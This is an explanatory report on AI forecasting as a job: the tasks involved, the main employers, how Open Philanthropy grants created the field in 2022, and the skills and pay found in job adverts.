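# Forecasting AI as a job: what the work involves and how the roles arose

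## What an AI forecaster does and who employs one

An AI forecaster's job is to estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and how it will affect the world. Some estimates cover the next few months, such as how well the next model will do on a mathematics test. Others are about the year when machines might be able to do most human work. Their employers are mainly small research groups and non-profit organisations, though a few consultancies, AI companies and government teams also employ forecasters.

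AI forecasters often assess newly released models for clients. A client, perhaps an investment firm or a ministry, wants to know within days whether a new model is better than the progress of earlier models would suggest. *Researcher, Consultations*, a job advert from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI with a closing date in October 2025, describes this service. Epoch AI's staff usually send clients a brief a few days after a major release. The briefs cover what the model can do and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Clients with smaller queries message the researchers on Slack and get an analysis within a day.

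The researcher compares the new model's score with the trend in earlier scores. Suppose that the best score on some test has risen by about 12 points a year, and that individual models have scored within 3 points of that trend line. A new model arrives six months after a leading model that was on the line, so its expected score is 6 points higher. If it scores 11 points higher, the 5-point gap is larger than the usual scatter, which gives the researcher a reason to call the model off-trend. That reason is still weak, because the developer may have reported the best of many runs or used far more computing power on each problem than earlier models did, and a single point above a line can be a fluke. The job therefore includes checking developers' claims. Epoch AI gives as examples a laboratory's report of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and claims about what it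 cost the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train its R1 model.

Researchers also use "AI forecaster" for software that makes forecasts itself, usually a language model with some tools around it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduces a regularly updated test of how accurate such software is. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also studies human forecasters, so the two subjects share some researchers. From here on, "AI forecaster" means a person and "AI forecasting system" means the software. Job adverts distinguish the two less clearly. Google DeepMind's advert for *Research Scientist, Strategic Bets* lists experience with prediction markets and forecasting benchmarks among the preferred qualifications, but most of the other requirements are programming and machine-learning skills, which suggests that the company wanted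 someone to build a forecasting system.

### Basic terms

Much talk about the future of AI is too vague to check. For example, "AI will put many people out of work" is compatible with almost any outcome. A *forecasting question* is worded precisely enough that anyone can later tell what the answer was. One example is "Will the US unemployment rate for December 2028, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes it, exceed 7%?" *Resolution* means settling such a question using a rule and a source that its writer chose in advance. The drawback of this precision is that the answer may not reveal much about AI, since an ordinary recession could also push the rate past 7% and make the question resolve "yes".

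Forecasters answer in probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good answer. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions.

Many forecasters start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The research group AI Impacts collects data on how often various technologies have jumped ahead abruptly instead of improving step by step, and gives this as an example of its work in its job advert *Research Analyst*. Someone who wants the probability of a sudden leap in AI can begin with that frequency and adjust it for the ways AI differs from other technologies. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about how large that adjustment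 should be.

*Superforecasters* are people whose forecasts placed among the most accurate in tournaments. The term comes from the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote a popular book about them. Most of the tournament questions resolved within a year or so, so a good record on them is weaker evidence about the same person's forecasts for 2040.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. One example is FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commissioned it from Epoch AI, and more than 70 mathematicians helped write the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*.

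Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* defines *transformative AI* as AI whose effect on society would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, no test score can establish that transformative AI has arrived. Another common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". *AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Two people whose dates differ by ten years may agree about the technology but have different levels in mind.

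### Research groups, platforms and panels

Epoch AI's paid briefs draw on a larger body of public work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes how its staff use open sources to track AI models, hardware and supercomputers. They also build benchmarks, test publicly available models on them and post the scores on a dashboard. The institute's main product is trend research, which consists of data series on AI and short analyses of where they are heading. Sevilla stresses that the institute makes no official policy recommendations, though its researchers may give their own opinions. Its current and former clients include the EU AI Office, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and a laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates.

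Forecasters have no data series to extrapolate for some questions about AI. AI Impacts took on such questions, including what the human brain suggests about the hardware needed for human-level performance, and whether AI might be relatively safe by default. Its staff break open-ended questions into parts that can be investigated, search the literature of several disciplines, and publish the results in an online knowledge base. They have also surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of the field.

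The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting itself. Its founders argued in their launch announcement that earlier research had shown forecasting could work under clean experimental conditions, but that it was not yet as useful to decision-makers as it could be. The institute mainly produces forecasts from panels of experts and skilled forecasters, on AI progress and other subjects. It also develops ways to reward honest forecasts about outcomes decades away, for which the usual method of waiting to see who was accurate is no help. Its researchers also collect conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a government adopts a policy and the probability if it does not.

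Metaculus runs a public website where anyone can forecast, and its main product is the crowd's combined forecast. After nine years of forecasts, the site held about 1.9 million predictions on some 10,000 questions, just over half of which had resolved. Metaculus is not a prediction market. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that participants stake no money and compete for tournament prizes and places on accuracy leaderboards. Most participants are therefore volunteers, and the jobs are in running the platform, writing questions and organising tournaments for clients.

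The AI Futures Project writes scenarios. Its first major release, in April 2025, was *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account of how increasingly powerful AI might arrive and what could follow. According to the project's *About Us* page, the team ran more than a dozen four-hour tabletop exercises in which participants play out the development of AGI, asked hundreds of people to comment on drafts, and obtained independent forecasts from an outside group, FutureSearch, to compare with its own. The project has since added a quantitative model of AI progress and a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which illustrates what its members recommend to US policymakers.

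Clients can buy probabilities on their own questions from a panel of forecasters. Good Judgment, a for-profit company that Tetlock co-founded, has a network of superforecasters who work together on clients' questions, and the Swift Centre in Britain offers a similar service. AI is only one of many subjects these panels cover. Metaculus also has a panel, and says one member has worked on projects about AI, the conflict in Ukraine and regional supply chains.

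Funders are more often customers for forecasts than employers of forecasters. The foundation Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made a grant of $2.75 million for the Metaculus platform. It said it expected the grant to lead to more accurate and better calibrated forecasts in its own fields, including AI (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus Platform Development*, 2024). But the careers adviser 80,000 Hours also recommends the foundation as an employer in *Forecasting research and implementation*, since a grantmaker has to judge which problems will matter in ten years.

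### AI companies and governments

Few forecasting jobs inside AI companies are publicly documented, and most of them include other duties. The best-known forecaster to hold one is Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project. OpenAI hired him after he published a forecast of the years up to 2026 on his blog. He worked on its governance team and, The Star reported, wrote detailed internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with the AI 2027 scenario, the job limited how far he could speculate in public, and a promised sequel to the forecast did not appear until he had left.

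OpenAI later gave the task to a team. The hiring notice *OpenAI’s new Preparedness team is hiring* lists the team's work as forecasting, model evaluations and risk assessment for catastrophic risks. A more recent advert for the same team, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, is for someone who identifies, models and forecasts severe risks from advanced AI and explains to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worthwhile. At Google DeepMind, forecasting is part of more theoretical work. The team advertising for a *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* includes "quantitative forecasting of AI progress" among its key questions, along with how to test systems that outperform people.

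Forecasting work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is harder to identify from outside. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 to study the effects of AI on society, it mentioned current "efforts around forecasting AI progress". In May, Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which has four areas, none of them specifically forecasting. Anthropic's advert for the Institute's analysts contains nothing about forecasting. The clearest forecasting job at the company is *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, whose duties include building forecasting tools and publishing forecasts of GDP, productivity and unemployment under a range of assumptions about how capable AI becomes.

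The British government is the best-documented example of a government that employs AI forecasters. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a Strategic Awareness team that briefs senior decision-makers on where AI is going. A researcher there may lead work on "AI capability trends and forecasts" (AISI, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, 2025) or work on implications such as effects on the labour market. The research lead's job involves foreseeing and tracking possible paths to AGI, partly through scenarios (AISI, *Strategic Awareness*). The institute has published some of its work on trends, notably in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

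Governments also buy this work from outside organizations. Epoch AI's *Support us* records that the department that houses the AI Security Institute has repeatedly engaged Epoch AI, and that the EU AI Office paid for technical consultations in 2026. It is unknown how many civil servants elsewhere forecast AI under some other job description.

### Titles and tasks

Few of these people have "forecaster" as their title. Epoch AI advertises for a "Researcher / Senior Researcher" in *Join us in understanding the path of AI*. Eli Lifland is a "Research Lead" at the AI Futures Project, though he specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting platform. The organisation itself used to be called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. The main exception is the Metaculus panel, whose members are called "Pro Forecasters" and work project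 by project. Searching job boards for "forecaster" will therefore miss most of the field. The job is easier to recognise by its five tasks.

The first is writing forecasting questions and collecting other people's answers to them. Collecting estimates by survey, interview or tournament is called *elicitation*, and combining many people's forecasts into one is called *aggregation*. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute do this work day to day.

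The second task is measuring trends, which includes compiling data and fitting trend lines to them. The third is modelling, which is needed when several quantities affect one another and a trend line is not enough. Epoch AI, for example, once sought an economist to work on a model of automation in which AI development and economic growth interact, and expected the economist to produce two to four leading reports a year.

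Scoring, the fourth task, means comparing forecasts with what happened. A platform can do this automatically once a question resolves. Forecasters who write long scenarios have to improvise. The AI Futures Project, for example, offered $100 to anyone who found an error in *AI 2027* and proposed bets to anyone who disagreed with a forecast.

The fifth task is advising, which can mean writing a brief for a minister's office or taking a private call. Epoch AI sells one-hour calls with a senior analyst, preparation included, at four working days' notice. Many jobs combine several of the five tasks. Epoch AI recently advertised for one researcher to start new investigations into AI trends, manage research projects and look after some of its consulting clients.

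## How the jobs arose in 2022 and 2023

Before 2022, very few people forecast AI for a living. That year, two new research organisations and the forecasting website Metaculus began advertising AI forecasting jobs, and AI Impacts more than tripled its staff. Most of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

### Forerunners

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters, had spent decades measuring how well people predict political and economic events. His best-known results came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. He concluded that forecasting is a skill, that some people have much more of it than others, and that training improves it.

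The careers adviser 80,000 Hours took its view of the profession largely from Tetlock. Its review of forecasting careers, released in a narrated version in October 2021, presented forecasting as a way into institutional decision-making, the study of how governments and other large bodies reach judgements and how they could do it better. The current version still describes two main routes. One is research in a behavioural-science laboratory, which would very likely require a PhD in psychology or a related subject. The other is to work in government or as a consultant and persuade colleagues to adopt techniques that have been shown to work. Readers might apply these skills to AI, nuclear security or biological risks. The review gives little advice on measuring trends in computing power, though it lists AI Impacts as a recommended employer.

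AI Impacts was the forerunner most like today's employers. In 2016 it asked machine-learning researchers when AI would match human abilities. Katja Grace, the lead author of the resulting paper, considered the experts' dates only weak evidence and thought much better ways of forecasting technology might exist. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her, the group was already looking for part-time and full-time researchers, but it stayed tiny, with two full-time staff at the start of 2022.

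Other people did similar work in jobs elsewhere. At OpenAI, Danny Hernandez measured how fast developers were increasing the computing power they used to train models, and how much less of it they needed as algorithms improved. Researchers at Open Philanthropy estimated when transformative AI would arrive, most famously in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. The foundation wanted these estimates for its own decisions, since the case for spending heavily on AI safety depends partly on how soon powerful AI will come.

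### Epoch AI, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Seven researchers founded Epoch AI, at first called Epoch, in April 2022 and announced it in June. Earlier that year, before founding it, they had published data on the computing power used to train more than 100 machine-learning models, which The Economist and the OECD used. The founders had mostly technical backgrounds, in fields such as machine learning, statistics, economics and physics. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had previously led strategy at Metaculus.

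In the announcement, Epoch AI said that good answers about the arrival of transformative AI would require "a field of AI forecasting", and that it meant to help build one. It planned to collect data on the previous two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extend them. It also planned to build quantitative models, using methods from economics and statistics, to predict when and how advanced AI would be developed. The researchers would use the trends to choose the numbers to put into the models, and would use the models to work out which trends most needed measuring. Epoch AI expected to fill two to four full-time posts that summer, at salaries from $60,000 for beginners to $80,000 for senior staff. Rethink Priorities, a larger research charity, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and administered the new group's money.

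That money came from a $1.96 million grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* dates to June 2022. By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the organisation had 13 staff, some of them part-time, equivalent to nine full-time employees. It was then trying to raise $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023, and its budget for the first year, about $2.64 million, was larger than the founding grant.

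Metaculus was already well established when Open Philanthropy recommended a $5.5 million grant for its platform and services in May 2022, partly because it expected better planning tools to help reduce extreme risks from AI. On 12 September, Metaculus (2022) announced that it was building a team dedicated to AI forecasting. Lawrence Phillips, previously a senior machine-learning engineer there, became AI Forecasting Lead, with three posts to fill. The company had about 12 staff, according to the Forecasting Newsletter (2022), so three hires would have enlarged it by about a quarter. The newsletter presumed that Open Philanthropy's grant was paying for the expansion.

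*Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting* (2022), a recruitment notice posted by christian in October, briefly describes the three jobs. The machine-learning engineer would organize the company's AI data and use models to forecast a very large number of questions. The quantitative research analyst would build models to test ideas about what drives AI progress. The research analyst, whose job was closest to the company's usual business, would write questions, run tournaments and work with the paid Pro Forecasters.

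Phillips did not stay long. In August 2023 he and Dan Schwarz, Metaculus's former chief technology officer, founded FutureSearch, according to a biography of Schwarz published by the Lifeboat Foundation. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems. Six of the ten people on its staff page used to work at Metaculus, including Metaculus's former directors of forecasting and engineering. Phillips is not on the page. It is unclear whether Metaculus filled all three posts it advertised in 2022. It continued to forecast AI, and Open Philanthropy has given it $532,400 for forecasting tournaments from the budget for risks from advanced AI.

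The Forecasting Research Institute announced itself on 13 December 2022, with Tetlock as chief scientist and a core team of six. Open Philanthropy had paid for Tetlock's planning work for the institute in October 2021. From June to October 2022, the team ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which over 200 experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity in the coming century.

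The Forecasting Research Institute was hiring research analysts, data analysts, content editors and research assistants. AI was only part of its programme. It planned to have experts help build "conditional trees", which set out earlier events that would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. It also wanted a quick, cheap test for finding accurate forecasters, and a kind of audit to show an organisation which of its internal disagreements mattered for its decisions. One reader who was thinking of applying to be a research assistant found the website rather vague and asked under the announcement what the job would involve in a typical week.

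Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists the Forecasting Research Institute's first main funding as $6,305,675 over three years, awarded in December 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The total was revised in June 2023, so the institute may have started with a different sum.

AI Impacts also grew from two to seven full-time staff in 2022, though one of the seven was still completing the hiring process in December. Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that more than 250 people had applied, which is about 50 for each new employee. Three of the five recruits were research analysts, one was a research assistant and one ran operations. Six interns also worked there over the summer.

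Despite this growth, the jobs were not very secure. AI Impacts ended the year with about $662,000, enough for five to eight months. It had recently received $546,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, and $364,893 from Open Philanthropy to cover three months. An analyst who joined that autumn was therefore working for an organisation that would need more donations before the following autumn.

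### Prizes, a job list and a grant programme

Funders also tried paying for forecasts without employing anyone. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead announced a competition run by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI or that a panel of superforecasters found informative.

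The Future Fund published its own probabilities and, for most of them, set thresholds above and below at which it would award a prize. It put the chance of AGI by the start of 2043 at 20%, for example, and would pay $500,000 to anyone whose analysis persuaded it to lower that figure to 10% or raise it to 45%. It offered the same sum for lowering its 60% chance of AGI by 2100 to 30%. The fund also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or lose most of its potential. The thresholds for that estimate were 7% and 35%.

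This was an unusual way to buy forecasts. Nobody could check an entry about 2043 for twenty years, so an entry had to win by being persuasive, whether or not it later proved right. An entrant who showed that 20% was about correct could not win one of the $500,000 prizes, however good the evidence, even though the fund would have learned something useful.

The fund never judged the entries. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a notice saying that the prizes would very probably not be paid. The collapse also affected AI Impacts, which had expected the Future Fund to cover the roughly $30,000 cost of its 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning experts. In December, Stewart and Grace were asking whether another donor would like to pay for it instead.

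Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest later that November, and Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened it on 10 March 2023. The two questions were almost the same as the Future Fund's: the probability of AGI by 2043, and the probability that losing control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The prizes were far smaller and totalled $225,000, for six essays that influenced the foundation's views. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners in September, from 135 entries. The contest could bring in new arguments, but the prize money came to less than $1,700 per entry, too little to support many people while they worked on them.

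At the same time, Open Philanthropy announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament. The prize rewarded a completed forecasting project that the foundation had not specifically funded.

On 10 February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *Jobs that can help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. The post had eight entries and was meant for people who believed that AI could make this the most important century in history. Karnofsky included forecasting, though with reservations, alongside work such as safety research, information security and government. It was the only entry he marked as possible to do part-time.

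Karnofsky's examples included Metaculus and Good Judgment, which produce probabilities on all sorts of world events. He wanted forecasts on questions such as when AI systems would be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity, and whether a given kind of safety research would succeed, but he thought it would be very hard to get good predictions with these organisations' methods. He advised interested readers to learn about forecasting and build a record on the public websites, which were free to join and mostly didn't pay forecasters.

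This was modest encouragement from a leader of the foundation that had just paid for several teams of full-time staff. One possible reason is that Karnofsky was thinking mainly of general-purpose forecasting. He listed open-ended research on AI strategy under a separate heading and noted that a few of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy did it. He was reluctant to recommend that work widely because he thought it suited people who needed very little guidance.

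In 2024 the foundation made forecasting an official area for grants, with its own budget and two full-time employees (Benjamin Tereick, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, 2024). Tereick had joined in August 2023 to lead the work. His colleague Javier Prieto came from the AI governance team, which had handled forecasting grants until then. The two also looked after forecasting inside the foundation, where staff often predicted the outcomes of the grants they approved. The programme was not limited to AI. One of the largest earlier grants, almost $8 million, had gone to a University of Maryland laboratory for two platforms that would answer policymakers' questions.

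Many readers were unconvinced. The announcement was also posted on a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The two most popular comments there were both sceptical, and both scored higher than the announcement itself. One commenter, Grayden, wrote that forecasting appeals to curious people with scientific training who like games, and that nobody had yet made a robust case for spending charitable money on it. The other, Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, thought most of the foundation's forecasting grants were worth much less than its AI safety grants. He excluded grants that were mainly about AI, such as Epoch AI's, so his criticism was aimed mainly at the public platforms and largely did not apply to AI trend research.

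### Why the jobs appeared when they did

The hiring began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started it. By then, Epoch AI was seven months old, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was over and Metaculus had been recruiting for eleven weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute announced itself two weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the foundation had been paying for its planning since 2021. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause of the later posts in government and industry. OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in the autumn of 2023, and the British government opened what is now the AI Security Institute at about the same time.

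But AI had been surprising people before ChatGPT. The best-known evidence is a contest run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters badly underestimated the following year's scores on some benchmarks. By the time he published the results in July 2022, Epoch AI had been founded and both it and Metaculus had their grants, so this surprise came too late to explain either the founding or the grants. Earlier advances in language models could have had the same effect, and probably did make the subject seem more urgent. People disagreed at the time, though, about how surprised to be. The Forecasting Newsletter for September 2022 noted that the blogger nostalgebraist had warned against treating it as settled that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected.

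Another possible cause is that many people were already forecasting as a hobby. By September 2022 Metaculus had collected more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. Employers could recruit from this group, whose members already knew what calibration was. Some were also used to working for very little. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania offered forecasters $20 plus $25 for each market they took part in, the newsletter described this pay as low in absolute terms but high for anyone who enjoyed forecasting anyway.

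Hobbyist forecasting does less to explain why the jobs arose when they did, because hobbyists had been active for years before anyone offered them jobs in AI. A supply of volunteers also gives employers less reason to pay for forecasts, which fits Karnofsky's view that people could do this work part-time. Enthusiasm for forecasting competitions may have influenced donors instead. A commenter under Tereick's announcement argued that this enthusiasm had distorted priorities, since thousands of people in effective altruism knew forecasting mainly as enjoyable competitions. Another commenter, Habryka, replied that the movement's interest in forecasting was much older than the forecasting websites. He guessed that work on AI timelines had changed where altruistic donors put their money in recent years more than any other research had.

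Habryka's remark suggests a stronger explanation, that a large donor wanted the forecasts. In essays written before Epoch AI existed, Karnofsky had complained that there was no "field of AI forecasting" and no expert consensus like the one on climate change. The founders of Epoch AI used the same phrase for what they meant to build. When they listed the people whose decisions their work should inform, they put grantmakers first, ahead of policymakers and technical researchers. One of their two advisers, Tom Davidson, worked at Open Philanthropy. The foundation later paid Epoch AI another $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. It had used similar language for its essay contest.

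The foundation also wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts. It commissioned a study of how well three science-fiction authors, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, had predicted the future, and Karnofsky drew on the results when he defended the foundation's spending on AI safety. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the same kind of evidence in 2022, found that futurists had a poor record, and accused Karnofsky of overstating the results to suit his conclusion. The newsletter's author thought Luu was partly right but too harsh, for example because he gave no credit to predictions that came true a few years late. Whoever was right, the foundation had a practical need for research on forecasting, and there was a risk that it would read the research too favourably.

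The size of the grants supports this explanation. Open Philanthropy had funded forecasting projects since 2015, and one of its early grants to Metaculus was $100,000 for a tournament on AI. Its 2022 awards to Metaculus, Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts total about $14.1 million, counting the institute's revised three-year total in full. Not all of that money was for work on AI, but it paid for most of the new jobs. The Future Fund was gone after November 2022, which left no other donor of comparable size in the field.

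Researchers would probably have gone on forecasting AI without Open Philanthropy's demand for the work, some of them unpaid or between other duties. Epoch AI's founders had published their first dataset before the foundation's money arrived, so the grant may have been a response to a good proposal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went ahead without specific funding from the foundation, and AI Impacts received more from Tallinn in 2022 than from the foundation. The foundation's demand better explains why so many researchers could forecast AI as a full-time job, and why this happened in 2022.

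### The same employers by 2026

Epoch AI grew well beyond its first plan. Open Philanthropy gave it a second general grant of $6,922,565, more than it had been trying to raise from all donors for its next two years. In 2022 it introduced itself as a group forecasting the development of transformative AI, but by 2025 its main product was trend research, and it also sold advice. The founding team has partly dispersed. Lennart Heim, for instance, now works mainly at RAND, where he leads research on computing power.

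The Forecasting Research Institute also expanded. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes a later award of $10,080,000 over three years, 60% more than the first award, which also covered three years. AI has become the institute's main subject, and most of its money has gone to studying AI progress and its effects or to automating forecasting research, which includes its work on ForecastBench.

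The foundation gave Metaculus less each time it renewed the platform's funding, from $5.5 million in 2022 to $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. The company did not necessarily shrink, since it also earns money by running tournaments for clients. But the AI team it announced in 2022 did not become a separate institution like the other two, and the team's first leader moved to a company that tries to automate the work.

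Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. As recently as December 2025, it had been inviting proposals for using AI to improve forecasts and decisions. Coefficient Giving says it will continue to make important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects that apply there have to compete with other work on AI, which was the comparison Lifland had made two years earlier. Projects about AI itself will probably compete more easily than general-purpose platforms.

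## What employers ask for, how they select and what they pay

Job adverts are the best public evidence of what employers want from an AI forecaster, but weaker evidence of how staff spend their days. AI Impacts, for example, told applicants for its research analyst post that their duties would depend partly on their own strengths. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute both encourage people to apply even if they lack some of the skills in the advert, so the requirements are less strict than they look.

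Many of the adverts survive only as copies on job boards, and the boards can introduce mistakes. One board showed an average salary of $115,000 beside a job for which Epoch AI offered about $100,000. Another board's heading for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Strategy Fellow* job gives the salary of $80,000 to $130,000 a year as an hourly rate.

The table below compares nine sets of openings. The two oldest are analyst posts on the AI team that Metaculus announced in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's research analyst row combines two adverts. The pay comes from the institute's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst*, which covers both grades. The skills come from a longer research analyst advert that a job board published without naming the employer. That advert is almost certainly the institute's too, since its health insurance and leave terms match those in the institute's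 other adverts word for word. Two newer adverts, Epoch AI's *(Senior) Researcher* and Metaculus's *Analyst / Project Delivery Associate*, show what the same employers wanted later.

| Employer and post | Date | Main duties | Skills the employer wanted | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Research Analyst | October 2022 | Write questions, run tournaments, talk to experts, write public and confidential reports | No separate list; independent thinking about AI's future | "Competitive" |
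| Metaculus, Quantitative Research Analyst | October 2022 | Build causal models and simulations, including a public model of the path to transformative AI | Broad AI knowledge, causal inference, mathematics, statistics, computing | "Competitive" |
| AI Impacts, Research Analyst | Undated | Plan investigations, review literature, find and analyse data, write | Past success in research, analysis and writing; no particular credentials | $90,000–120,000 |
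| Forecasting Research Institute, Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst | Undated | Help design studies and surveys, write questions, write up results | General research skills, clear writing, interest in quantitative forecasting | $70,000–130,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Content Editor (part-time) | Undated | Write questions, summarise forecasters' reasons, interview experts | Concise writing, attention to detail, interest in forecasting | From $20 an hour |
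| Epoch AI, Researcher, Consultations | October 2025 | Answer clients' questions, make estimates, check technical claims | Estimation, fast learning, research experience in some part of AI production | About $100,000 |
| Epoch AI, (Senior) Researcher | By March 2026 | Propose and start research projects, track new models, manage some clients | The same, plus strong coding | $100,000–250,000 |
| Metaculus, Analyst / Project Delivery Associate | Undated, after 2024 | Run client projects, write questions, find new clients | Project management, client relations, writing | $90,000–140,000 |
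| AI Futures Project, Policy Researcher and general expression of interest | June 2026 | No details on the job board | No details beyond 5–9 years' experience for the policy post | $150,000–200,000 and $120,000–200,000 |

### The skills that recur

Epoch AI wants people who can estimate a quantity from very little information and explain how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a client asks how many AI chips a new data centre holds, and the only public figure is its power capacity of 100 megawatts. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, might draw between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, so a full site would hold 50,000 to about 71,000 chips. If the owner has installed only 60% to 90% of the planned equipment, the range becomes about 30,000 to 64,000. A good answer includes the range and both assumptions, so that the client can revise it after learning more.

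Such estimates depend on knowing something about how companies make AI. For its consultations job, Epoch AI required research experience in at least one part of that process, such as hardware, data centres, power supply or AI research. One was enough, presumably because colleagues knew the others and the company also wanted people who learn quickly. Metaculus required more of its technical staff. Its *Machine Learning Engineer*, the third job on its 2022 team, needed deep and broad knowledge of machine learning, and experience of extracting information from text and building databases of linked facts.

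AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute ask for less technical knowledge. AI Impacts treats machine learning as a useful extra, alongside economics, neuroscience and the history of technology. This difference makes sense because a researcher judging whether a developer's stated training cost is credible needs to know what training involves, while an editor summarising experts' reasons can ask the experts.

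Statistics matters most in the modelling jobs. Metaculus wanted its quantitative analyst to understand causal inference, methods for telling whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it. For instance, AI models that use more computing power tend to score better, but the companies that can afford the most computing power may also employ the best researchers. A statistical model that ignored this would overestimate how much extra computing power alone could achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute prefers research analysts to have some data skills but does not require it.

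Epoch AI required strong coding skills in its later advert for researchers, but not in its earlier consultations advert. It also once advertised a more junior job, for a research data analyst to read machine-learning papers, extract figures from them and keep the datasets clean. Applicants needed to know the programming language Python and be able to find important papers that their colleagues had missed.

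All of these employers want good writers, but for different readers. AI Impacts publishes in academic and encyclopedic styles. Epoch AI's consultants have to turn technical details into conclusions that a client can act on. Metaculus's 2022 research analyst was to write some reports to interest the public and others only for the organisations that would use them to make decisions.

The analyst job in Metaculus's later advert still includes writing forecasting questions, but the requirements are now mostly about managing projects and winning clients. Applicants need no knowledge of AI or experience of forecasting. Open Philanthropy's grants to the platform had shrunk with each renewal, which would give the company a reason to hire people who could bring in other income. But the advert is for the client programmes team, so it may reveal little about what Metaculus would now want from an AI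 specialist.

### Degrees and forecasting records

None of these employers requires a doctorate. Epoch AI invited applications to its consultations team "regardless of background, experience, or credentials". AI Impacts has employed a magazine editor, someone with a physics PhD, and several philosophy graduate students, and expects future candidates to be just as varied.

More surprisingly, hardly any of these employers require a record of accurate forecasts. AI Impacts would welcome a strong record on a site such as Metaculus, but says many strong candidates will not have one. Epoch AI calls previous forecasting experience "nice to have". The Forecasting Research Institute wants its analysts to be familiar with quantitative forecasting and interested in it, which does not require having made many forecasts.

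One possible reason employers don't strictly require a good record in forecasting tournaments is that these are research jobs. Much of the work is collecting data, designing surveys and writing reports, and a good tournament record doesn't guarantee that someone can do those things. Employers may also doubt that success on short-term political questions carries over to AI. A strict requirement would exclude many capable economists and engineers who have never entered a tournament.

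Track records matter far more on panels that pay people just to forecast. The research organisation RAND runs a forecasting platform whose professional panel consists mainly of the platform's most accurate and active participants. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, panel members spend 8 to 10 hours a month on the work, update their forecasts at least every two weeks and write down their reasons. A few places go to outsiders, and in *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* the initiative asks them for evidence of a top-50 ranking on a popular site such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open.

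Accurate forecasters sometimes earn a high hourly rate. Mercor's *Superforecaster*, a contract job on an AI research project, offered applicants in the United States $140 to $245 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants needed a recognised affiliation with a forecasting organisation. Most people do this kind of work alongside another job, since it comes with no promise of a permanent post.

None of the research jobs requires the psychology doctorate or government career that 80,000 Hours describes in its review. There, 80,000 Hours asks would-be researchers whether they have a chance of getting into a relevant PhD programme at a top-30 school, and everyone else whether they know how to influence decisions in a bureaucracy.

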